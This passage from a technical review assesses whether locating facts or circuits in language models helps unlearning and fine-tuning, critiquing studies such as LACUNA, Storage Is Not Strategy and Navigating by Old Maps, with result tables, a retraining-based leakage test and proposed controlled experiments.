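Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built models in which the location of personal data is known down to individual weights, and they did include a retraining test. They created the models as follows:

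1. They took 1,200 invented people, with details such as email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's license numbers, and divided them into six groups.
2. They assigned each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights. The eligible weights were all those outside the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers.
3. They continued the training of two models, OLMo2 1B and OLMo3 7B, on ordinary text mixed with text about these people. Ordinary text could change every weight, but text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group.
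4. They kept the people whose details the model could reproduce. For each type of detail, they set aside 100 people to forget, from three of the groups, and 100 to retain, from the other three.

They then tested four unlearning methods. AlphaEdit edits a few early-to-middle layers, and MemFlex uses gradients to select parts of the model. SimNPO trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely, without choosing a location. OracleGrad is given the weights that belong to the three forget groups and trains only those, to raise the error on the forget set and lower it on the retain set.

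### How precisely the methods hit the weights

Boglioni and colleagues measured precision with the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. They scored each weight by how unlearning changed it. The AUC is the probability that a random weight from those assigned to the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from the rest. An AUC of 0.5 means the method changed weights indiscriminately, and 1 means the scores separate the two sets of weights perfectly. The researchers scored changes in several ways, including by size and by whether the change reversed what the weight had learned, and reported the most favourable result for each method.

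These are the results for email addresses. "Still predicted" is the share of the forgotten addresses' tokens that the model still got right, and "MMLU" is the change in its score on that broad knowledge test, in percentage points.

| Method | 1B: AUC | 1B: still predicted | 1B: MMLU | 7B: AUC | 7B: still predicted | 7B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2% | +0.1 | 0.500 | 37.1% | +0.2 |
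| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8% | −1.5 | 0.500 | 1.6% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7% | −1.8 | 0.512 | 9.8% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6% | −1.2 | 0.911 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

SimNPO suppressed most of the answers although its changes were nearly indiscriminate, which fits Lee and colleagues' finding. In the larger model, it lowered MMLU by 25 to 31 points across the four types of detail. OracleGrad caused at least as much forgetting in that model and did little damage, despite its simpler objective.

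OracleGrad's high AUC is almost guaranteed, because it could change only the right weights. The assigned weights were scattered at random, so every eligible layer contained about the same share of them, and a method that selects whole layers could not have raised its AUC by choosing better ones. The test shows that AlphaEdit and MemFlex don't identify the right individual weights, and their low scores did not improve when only the parts they edited were checked. It does not show whether causal tracing or patching can find the right layers in an ordinary model.

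An AUC near 0.5 can also result from changing too few weights. If a method changed a tenth of the assigned weights and no others, its AUC based on size of change would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, even though every change was in the right place. This can't explain SimNPO's result, because SimNPO was free to change the whole model.

### What leaked after retraining

To see whether the forgotten details could return, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on the details of other invented people. They then prompted it 200 times about each of the 100 forgotten people and counted the people whose details appeared at least once. They say they used the same recipe as in their earlier instruction tuning, which would mean the retraining changed only small adapters in the last two layers. Training on other people's details could not have taught the model the forgotten ones, so any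 real recovery must have drawn on information elsewhere in the model.

Models leaked many people's email addresses after unlearning with AlphaEdit or MemFlex, fewer with SimNPO, and the fewest with OracleGrad. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise unlearning erases information while imprecise unlearning only hides it.

There were important exceptions:

- SimNPO and OracleGrad resisted equally well on the numerical fields, phone numbers and driver's license numbers.
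- MemFlex leaked no phone numbers at all in the 7B model, despite an AUC of 0.500.
- For driver's license numbers, SimNPO and OracleGrad leaked the details of the same people, who may simply be harder to forget.
- The 7B model consistently leaked much less than the 1B model. The researchers don't know whether larger models really forget better or whether the attack was too weak.

The exceptions on numerical fields weaken the link between precision and durability. An email address is often partly predictable from a name, so some apparent leaks over 200 attempts could be lucky guesses. A driver's license number is much harder to guess, so leaks of these numbers are better evidence that the model retains the information, and the informed method had no advantage over SimNPO on them. Running the same attack on a model that was never trained on these people's data would show how many leaks to expect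 from guessing.

The comparison also lacks the control that Lee and colleagues used. OracleGrad and SimNPO differ in their objectives, in how many weights they train, and in where those weights are. Isolating the effect of location would require running OracleGrad's objective on an equal number of randomly chosen weights.

The experiment shows how much knowing a location may help, but because training imposed these locations, it doesn't show that ordinary models have them. When Boglioni and colleagues assigned only 1% or 2% of the weights to each group, the models failed to memorize the details reliably. Models also memorized more when training could change every weight. A model trained without these restrictions might therefore spread such details across more weights, though it might also use a small set that suits them better than a random one. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge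 in ordinary models may not be very localized, and suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data could confine it to chosen weights from the start.

### When accurate storage gives the wrong advice

Accurately locating a fact in a model may be little help in choosing which weights to train to unlearn it. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) injected synthetic facts into Qwen2.5-7B through two known sets of weights. Their localization score identified where a fact was stored with an AUC of 0.981. To unlearn 36 facts, they compared training a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of weights added to the model, with training the model's own weights. The better place to train was where the fact was stored in only 17 of the 36 cases.

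That figure is close to chance because training the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts. If half the facts were stored in each place, as the 18 pairs in the localization test suggest, a rule of training where the fact is stored would be wrong for about half of them, however accurate the localization was. The experiment shows that one kind of update can be so much more effective than another that where a fact is stored hardly affects which weights to train. It compares two different kinds of weights, so it doesn't show that storage location would be irrelevant when choosing among similar weights.

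Qian and colleagues also compared methods for choosing similar weights (columns of an MLP matrix). One method used activation patching, and another chose at random. Each method's score is the gain in forgetting minus the damage to other abilities, and the table shows that score minus the score for random selection. The two datasets use different scales, so only the signs can be compared between them. NPO is an earlier version of SimNPO.

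| Method for choosing weights | TOFU, NPO | TOFU, SimNPO | LACUNA, NPO | LACUNA, SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | −0.025 | −0.091 | −0.017 | +0.281 |
| Storage score | −0.028 | −0.155 | +0.735 | +0.454 |
| MemFlex | −0.090 | −0.203 | +1.270 | +0.710 |
| WAGLE | −0.132 | −0.291 | +1.148 | +0.435 |

On TOFU, random selection beat all four of these methods, and seven of the nine that Qian and colleagues tested. On LACUNA, nearly every method beat random selection. Activation patching did worse than random selection in three of the four settings. The datasets differ in too many ways to say why the results reversed, but the results rule out a general claim that the choice of weights never matters for immediate forgetting. The gains on LACUNA are unlikely to come from finding the assigned weights, because those were spread evenly over the columns. However, some columns may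 have learned more than others.

The best choice also depended on the objective. A method based on causal effects ranked first of ten on LACUNA with NPO and eighth with SimNPO. Qian and colleagues therefore score each group of weights by what the planned update is likely to do there:

score = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the predicted gain in forgetting from a small update to that group. R and P are the predicted damage to retained and specially protected behaviour, N is the change in neutral behaviour, and ε is a small constant to prevent division by zero. The full method, which can also revise the selection during training, usually did best on TOFU but beat random selection by only 0.005 and 0.007. With a third objective on LACUNA, five of eight competing methods had higher average scores than it did. Predicting the effect of an update has not reliably led to a better selection,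 though it seems more sensible than asking where a fact is stored.

### Which claims the studies jointly allow

Each study lacks at least one feature needed to show that unlearning requires targeting the right location. The table includes Guo and colleagues' experiments on fact lookup, in which unlearning by training the whole model often resisted retraining about as well as unlearning by training the lookup layers.

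| Experiment | Location known for certain | Equal-sized random control | Retraining test | Knowledge from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, controlled test | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues, CLUE | No | No | No | Yes |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Qian and colleagues, controlled test | Yes | No | No | No |
| Guo and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

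Good evidence shows that a model can stop giving an answer without any change to the weights that learned it, so even complete success on the forget set does not confirm a location. Weaker evidence suggests that knowing the location makes unlearning less damaging and more durable. OracleGrad combined strong forgetting with little damage, and it resisted the attack at least as well as SimNPO in every reported comparison. But there was no random control, so that advantage could come from training fewer weights or from the objective. Qian and colleagues add that knowing where a fact is stored is not enough to decide where to train.

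In one missing experiment, researchers could use OracleGrad's objective to train an equal number of random weights outside all six groups, tune it equally well, and repeat the retraining attack. This would be fairly easy because LACUNA's models and weight assignments are public. If the forgotten details returned more often than after training the assigned weights, location would matter for removal in these models. Otherwise, OracleGrad's advantage would have another explanation.

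### A test on naturally learned knowledge

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, studied knowledge that two language models had acquired in ordinary training. They identified vectors in the models that seem to encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, but directly disabling the vectors removed the associated knowledge and made the models less susceptible to adversarial attacks. This suggests that some concepts have a location that unlearning can target, though the benchmark includes only concepts for which the researchers had found such a vector.

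*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that resistance to retraining depends on which weights move as well as how far they move. It favours changing weights that matter for the forget set but not for the retain set, and reports that unlearning is more durable after pruning weights chosen this way. Its tests include knowledge about cyberattacks. However, its score separates selective edits from whole-model updates much better than it ranks whole-model updates against one another, so the score may partly reflect how selective an edit is.

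A decisive test would use a model with public training data, small enough to train a second time without the documents that contain the chosen facts. The second model would show how quickly a model that never learned the facts picks them up. Researchers would then:

1. Fix the located weights before unlearning, using patching and at least one other method.
2. Draw many random sets of the same size, as in the control for steering, some matched by layer and type of matrix and some from other layers.
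3. Unlearn the facts at every set under the same conditions, and compare the results at equal levels of forgetting and general ability.
4. Retrain each model on unrelated facts of the same kind, and separately on half of the forgotten facts, then test the facts left out of retraining.

If the facts returned after edits to random sets of weights, but after edits to the located set stayed as inaccessible as in the model that never saw them, removal would depend on location and the method would have found a good one. If random sets in the same layers worked as well as the located weights but sets in other layers did worse, only the choice of layer would matter, not the finer localization. If the facts returned after every edit, either the information would be too widely spread for an edit of that size to remove, or the localization methods would have missed it. Repeating the test with larger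 sets would help distinguish these two explanations.

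## Whether fine-tuning only the located components helps

Researchers use the same locate-then-update procedure for unlearning and for fine-tuning that adds an ability, such as better arithmetic or a new language. They train only the circuit for the task and freeze the rest of the model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses this procedure to adapt two small Llama models to languages with little training text. Only the attention heads in the circuit and the normalization layers change, which together make up about 2.4% of the parameters. The reasoning is that if these heads carry out the task, training them should give more control than training the whole model.

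Localization is harder to use for adding an ability than for editing a known fact, because patching finds components that affect what the model does now. A model that can't yet do a task may have no circuit for it, and training may need to change components that had no patching effect beforehand.

### Why beating full fine-tuning proves little

As with unlearning, fine-tuning only the located components may beat full fine-tuning just because it changes fewer weights. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) trained small random selections of a language model's weights and reached accuracy comparable to full fine-tuning. One model's average score over 11 tasks was 62.1 with 0.1% of its weights trained, 60.6 with 0.01%, and 57.0 with 0.001%. Since these selections involved no localization, a fair test has to compare training the located components with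 training an equal number of random ones of the same kinds.

### Free, located and random training

Chen and colleagues made this comparison on Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B in *Navigating by Old Maps*. They counted each weight matrix in an attention head or MLP layer as one component. The models had to learn a target task, such as arithmetic or Boolean logic, while keeping their answers on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Training minimized the sum of the errors on the two tasks.

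In Mistral-7B, they compared three conditions:

- Free training changed every component.
- Located training changed only the 800 components in the circuit found before training, roughly a fifth of the total.
- Random training changed 800 randomly chosen components, with the same mix of attention and MLP matrices.

On arithmetic, fine-tuning only the located components clearly beat unrestricted fine-tuning but had no substantial advantage over fine-tuning randomly chosen components. Chen and colleagues conclude that restricting training helps, perhaps because fewer parameters make the optimization easier, but that using the circuit to choose the components does not.

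Chen and colleagues also varied the number of components they trained from 500 to 4,000. Arithmetic accuracy stayed between 0.71 and 0.76 when they trained the located components and between 0.72 and 0.75 when they trained random ones. They report that training the located components works better at 3,000 to 3,500 components, but the gap is at most 0.04, and at that size the "circuit" contains nearly 80% of the model's components.

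The experiment provides little evidence about whether localization protects other abilities. Accuracy on OpenBookQA was 0.24 to 0.27 in both conditions, and guessing would give 0.25 because each question has four options, so there was hardly any ability left for localization to preserve. Chen and colleagues also describe the arithmetic results inconsistently. They write that accuracy never rose above its level before training, but elsewhere they put that level below 40% and report a gain of 33 points from free training.

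### How far circuits move during training

Chen and colleagues attribute the result to circuits moving during training, which makes a circuit found beforehand out of date. They measured this movement in three ways.

Circuit distance adds up how much the patching effect I of each connection e changes:

circuit distance = Σₑ |I(e) after − I(e) before|

If two connections have effects of 0.6 and 0.1 before training and 0.2 and 0.5 afterwards, the distance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Chen and colleagues also rescale the effects to compare tasks.

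Circuit stability is the average rank correlation between circuits found on two random fifths of the task's data. A low value means the circuit depends heavily on which examples the researcher used. Circuit conflict is the number of clashes between the target task's circuit and the OpenBookQA circuit, counted using the kind of logical formula CLUE uses for unlearning.

When every component could change, the circuits moved on every task. These are the distances in Mistral-7B for two tasks that rely mainly on attention and two that rely more on MLP layers, in units of 10⁻⁵:

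| Task | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Induction (continuing repeated text) | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 |
| FEVER (facts) | 1.15 | 0.46 |
| zsRE (facts) | 1.20 | 0.41 |

Chen and colleagues associate attention with skills and MLP layers with knowledge. On their account, skills move to new components during training, while knowledge mostly stays in the same ones. Fine-tuning only the located components would then fail for skills, because it freezes the components the skills would move to. It would appear to succeed in knowledge editing and unlearning, because the components located before training are still roughly the right ones.

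The distances are weaker evidence for this than they look. Each distance is a sum, so a group with more connections can score higher even if no single connection changes more. The distances also include sampling noise, which Chen and colleagues do not subtract. For arithmetic, the stability of the attention part was only 0.45, meaning that two samples of the same data gave quite different rankings for the same model. Two circuits from an untrained model would therefore also lie some distance apart.

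Circuits also moved when Chen and colleagues trained the model on 500 examples it already answered correctly. The attention distances were still 0.80 to 1.06 on three tasks, while accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points. Movement alone therefore doesn't show that learning required new components. On one of these tasks, choosing between "he" and "she", the MLP part moved slightly more than the attention part.

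Most importantly, circuit distance measures differences in connections, whereas localized fine-tuning trains selected components and freezes the rest. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) followed circuits through training on mathematical tasks and found that their components stayed very similar while the connections changed significantly. If that is typical, a circuit's connections could change thoroughly and the components located beforehand would still be good ones to train.

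Other studies suggest that the answer depends on how finely researchers divide the model. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares a Llama model trained for cybersecurity with a general-purpose one of the same design. Both recognize PowerShell commands by broadly the same route, but a different attention head in layer 12 dominates the late stage in each. The cybersecurity training would therefore have made a map of heads outdated, but not a map of layers. Fine-tuning can also change a circuit's size. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning roughly halved the number of connections in the circuits that a search returned.

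### Forgetting biology and forgetting induction

Chen and colleagues tested their account of skills and knowledge by making Mistral-7B unlearn the induction task and the biology questions in WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. Forgetting is 1 minus accuracy on the unlearned task, measured without any retraining, and "retained" is accuracy on OpenBookQA.

| Components trained | WMDP-Bio: forgetting | WMDP-Bio: retained | Induction: forgetting | Induction: retained |
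|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

The account predicts that located training will beat random training on biology but not on induction. The gaps in forgetting, 0.020 on biology and 0.003 on induction, fit that prediction. But after random training, the model still answered 28.4% of the biology questions correctly and only 4.8% of the induction prompts, so it had far more left to forget on biology. Located training lowered these figures to 26.4% and 4.5%, which is nearly the same proportional advantage on both tasks, about 7% of the remaining correct answers on biology and 6% on induction.

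A gap of 0.020 is also small. On a test with 1,000 questions, the difference between two accuracies near 0.27 would have a standard error of about 0.02 if the two models' errors were independent. Chen and colleagues ran five random seeds and describe the variation as narrow, but they don't say how large it was. Their results from training the model on induction with no second task are another reason for caution, because accuracy rose by 0.15 to 0.25 in the last epoch alone and finished at 0.88 for free, 0.92 for random and 0.89 for located training.

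The circuit distances also do not single out attention. Under free training, attention connections moved about 1.5 times as far as MLP connections on biology and 1.4 times as far on induction, and both moved more on induction. One result does fit the account. The MLP part of the circuit moved less under located training than under random training on biology (0.74 against 0.96), but not on induction (1.11 against 1.05).

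These gaps are too small to establish that localization works for knowledge because MLP layers are stable, or that it fails for skills because attention shifts, though they don't refute the idea either. With only one task of each type, any other difference between biology questions and repeated text could explain the contrast.

### Training the circuit found afterwards

If the problem is that the circuit was located before fine-tuning, locating it afterward should help. Chen and colleagues tested this on arithmetic. They fine-tuned the whole model, found the circuit in the fine-tuned model, returned to the original weights, and trained only the components in that circuit. They report substantial gains in accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA.

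This result is the paper's best evidence that the choice of components can matter. However, it doesn't provide a practical method, because finding the later circuit requires a model that has already been trained. The result could also be explained by the fact that a complete training run reveals which weights are worth changing. Selecting the components whose weights changed most might work equally well without any circuit. LoFiT also used training to select heads, by first learning a scaling factor for each.

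Less circuit movement during training did not reliably lead to better results. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of finding the arithmetic circuit. The method whose circuit moved most during training (1.55) gave the highest accuracy, 0.74, while the method whose circuit moved least (1.27) gave 0.73.

### Predicting the later circuit

Three of the same researchers then tried to predict the later circuit without a full training run. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, start from the scores that attribution patching gives to a model's components. They estimate what the scores will be after training:

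1. Train a copy of the model for one epoch on 1% of the data, at 1% of the usual learning rate. The small change in the weights, Δθ, gives the direction in which training is heading.
2. Measure how fast each component's score changes as the weights move in that direction, both at the current weights θ and at a point K times as far along.
3. Average the two rates, multiply by the distance, and add the result to the current score:

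predicted score = E(θ) + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

Here E is the current score and S is its gradient with respect to the weights. Suppose K is 10. Component A scores 1 now, and its score rises by 0.2 per step at first and 0.4 per step at the far point. The average rate is 0.3, so its predicted score is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4. Component B scores 3 now but loses 0.1 per step throughout, so its predicted score is 2. Located training usually selects by current score and would choose B, whereas selecting by predicted score would choose A.

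The formula may be more roundabout than necessary. Because S is the gradient of E, the added term approximates the difference between the score at θ + KΔθ and the score at θ. Researchers could compute the score at θ + KΔθ directly, but Chen, Zhu and Wang do not report how well that works.

They used the predicted scores in two ways. One was to train only the top 20% of individual weights. The other was to give every matrix a LoRA adapter, whose capacity depends on its rank, and assign higher ranks to matrices with higher scores. The random condition kept the same distribution of ranks. These are the accuracies for Mistral-7B on Boolean logic and arithmetic:

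| How they chose what to train | Logic, weights | Arithmetic, weights | Logic, adapters | Arithmetic, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 69.3 | 15.7 | 99.7 | 71.8 |
| Random | 88.3 | 43.8 | 99.6 | 76.4 |
| Scores before training | 87.5 | 55.8 | 99.8 | 83.5 |
| Scores after the short trial run | 92.8 | 87.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Predicted scores | 98.5 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

On language understanding, the choices differed by little more than 2 points.

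Selection by predicted scores did best, and on arithmetic its lead over random selection is far too large to dismiss as noise. But full fine-tuning is a poor baseline. The arithmetic questions have seven options, some of them strings such as "gkledns", so guessing would score 14.3%. Full fine-tuning scored 15.7%, which means it taught the model almost nothing. Chen, Zhu and Wang used one learning rate and three epochs for every condition, and a rate that works for a fifth of the weights may not work for all of them. These shared settings could also explain some of the differences between selections.

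In this experiment, using scores from before training to select what to fine-tune beat random selection on arithmetic by 12 points with individual weights and 7 points with adapters, but made almost no difference on logic. *Navigating by Old Maps* had found no substantial advantage on arithmetic. The two experiments used different question formats, and only the earlier one also required preserving performance on a second task. These differences may explain the conflicting results.

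Much of the improvement came from the short trial run alone, which raised arithmetic accuracy from 55.8% to 87.2% with individual weights and from 83.5% to 99.6% with adapters. On longer calculations, the trial run's scores became a much less reliable guide, while the predicted scores remained reliable.

It is less clear that the method succeeds because it foresees the circuit. On four other tasks, Chen, Zhu and Wang compared the 50 highest-ranked components with those of a fully trained model:

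| Scores used | Overlap, matrices | Overlap, individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18–24% | 20–26% |
| After the trial run | 18–22% | 18–20% |
| Predicted | 28–36% | 30–34% |

The predictions were closer, but they still missed about two thirds of the later top 50. The trial run did not bring the ranking any closer to the final circuit on these tasks, but it greatly improved arithmetic training. This may be because a trial run finds weights that are easy to train for the task, whether or not they are the ones the finished model depends on most.

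The choice of K also limits how far the method can be said to predict the fully trained model. Chen, Zhu and Wang found good values by comparing their predictions with that model, which nobody would have in advance. They did find a pattern that could guide the choice. Values from 10 to 80 worked for tasks the model could barely do, and values up to 10 worked for tasks it could mostly do.

### A selection before training that beat random

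Evidence from image models suggests that locating components before training can help. In *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Kialy and Ben-Artzi (2026) select attention heads and MLP blocks before training on the new task. They shuffle an image's patches to make the corrupted input, then use gradients to estimate how much patching each component's activations would change the output of an untrained classifier attached to the model. On a subset of CIFAR-100, training the selected components gave 90.4% accuracy, compared with 79.8% for a random selection with the same number of parameters.

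A gap of more than 10 points is hard to attribute to the number of parameters, but it could reflect the kinds of parts selected. In this model, one MLP block has as many parameters as 24 attention heads, so two selections of equal size can contain very different mixtures of the two. *Navigating by Old Maps* held that mixture constant. The result also depended on how Kialy and Ben-Artzi initialized the untrained classifier. With a more common initialization, the accuracy of the selected parts fell to 86.1%.

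They tuned more carefully than most. On six tasks, they gave two methods that select weights by gradient sensitivity a similar number of parameters and retuned those methods' learning rates. Their own selection still scored 1.5 to 4.1 points higher. They don't claim that the selected parts causally explain the model, and the advantage doesn't require that they do.

### Evidence that depth matters

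Researchers can also test whether location matters without finding a circuit. In *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) trained LoRA adapters either in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B or in only eight early, middle or late layers. The models had to learn new words, invented facts, rules about when to take an action, causal rules, and multi-step procedures.

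Adapters in eight layers have fewer parameters than adapters in 32, so Ramnauth and Scassellati ran two controls that matched the parameter counts, one by raising the rank of the regional adapters and the other by lowering the rank of the full set. The table shows how often the model gave a newly learned fact when asked directly or with a reworded question, and how often it could use the fact in new contexts.

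| Layers trained | Rank × layers | Fact learned | Used in new contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 × 32 = 256 | 88.3% | 82.9% |
| Early | 32 × 8 = 256 | 35.3% | 18.9% |
| Middle | 32 × 8 = 256 | 37.6% | 35.3% |
| Late | 32 × 8 = 256 | 50.1% | 62.4% |
| All | 2 × 32 = 64 | 87.2% | 86.0% |
| Early | 8 × 8 = 64 | 35.2% | 16.4% |
| Middle | 8 × 8 = 64 | 40.4% | 33.6% |
| Late | 8 × 8 = 64 | 50.9% | 65.1% |

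Reducing the number of trainable parameters in every layer made almost no difference, while confining them to one region did substantial harm. The effect of training fewer parameters therefore depends on whether researchers reduce the number throughout the model or exclude whole regions.

The best region also depended on what the model was learning. Early layers were best for learning new words, and middle layers were best for applying causal rules and procedures in new contexts. For rules about actions, late layers were best for learning the action and middle layers for learning when to withhold it. These patterns held under both controls.

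Some of the more detailed results are less certain. In the main experiment, training only the early layers on new words scored higher than training all layers on questions that test for misuse of those words (68.0% against 39.7% correct). In the lower-capacity control, training the early layers scored lower than training all layers (46.4% against 51.1%), even though the rank and number of early layers were the same as in the main experiment. Each figure averages only three runs.

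Ramnauth and Scassellati repeated the experiment in four other models. In all five models, fine-tuning late layers worked better than fine-tuning early ones for using facts in new contexts, by 8 to 63 points. For new words, early layers worked better in four models but did 48 points worse in Qwen2.5-14B. The choice of model explained more of the variation in these profiles (34%) than the type of learning did (25%), so a region that works in one model may be wrong for another.

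The study shows that the region trained can matter, but it doesn't show that patching finds the right region, because it tested broad bands of layers fixed in advance. Its result for facts even fits poorly with the usual localization. Guo and colleagues placed fact lookup in Llama-3-8B at layers 2 to 8, which probably covers most of the early band, where the adapters learned new facts least well. The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because Guo and colleagues trained whole MLP layers to overwrite facts the model already had, whereas the adapters had to add facts about things that were new to the model. Still, the layers where a model looks up existing facts may not be the best ones to train when adding new facts.

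### A task and controls that could settle the matter

A good test task is one the model cannot do at first and learns only partly in the time allowed, because differences are hard to see when scores are near chance or near the maximum. The task should also have a knowledge version and a skill version of similar difficulty. For example, a model could learn to translate made-up symbols into other symbols. In the knowledge version, the pairs would be arbitrary, and the test would use the same pairs in new sentences. In the skill version, a rule would generate the pairs, and the test would use symbols that never appeared in training. If Chen and colleagues are right about skills and knowledge, an old circuit should be a better guide to the arbitrary pairs than to the rule. The ability to be preserved should start well above chance.

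The random sets could follow the design described for unlearning, with the learning rate tuned separately for each set. Researchers should also train the components that change most in a short trial run. If these did as well as the circuit found after fine-tuning, the gain would come from knowing which weights are easy to train, and the search for a mechanism would have added nothing. If the circuit still did better, especially one found in a separate fine-tuning run with a different random seed, that would be good evidence that knowing the mechanism helps. Before attributing a failure to circuits that moved during fine-tuning, researchers should find the circuit twice in the original model, on separate samples, to measure how much of the apparent movement is noise.
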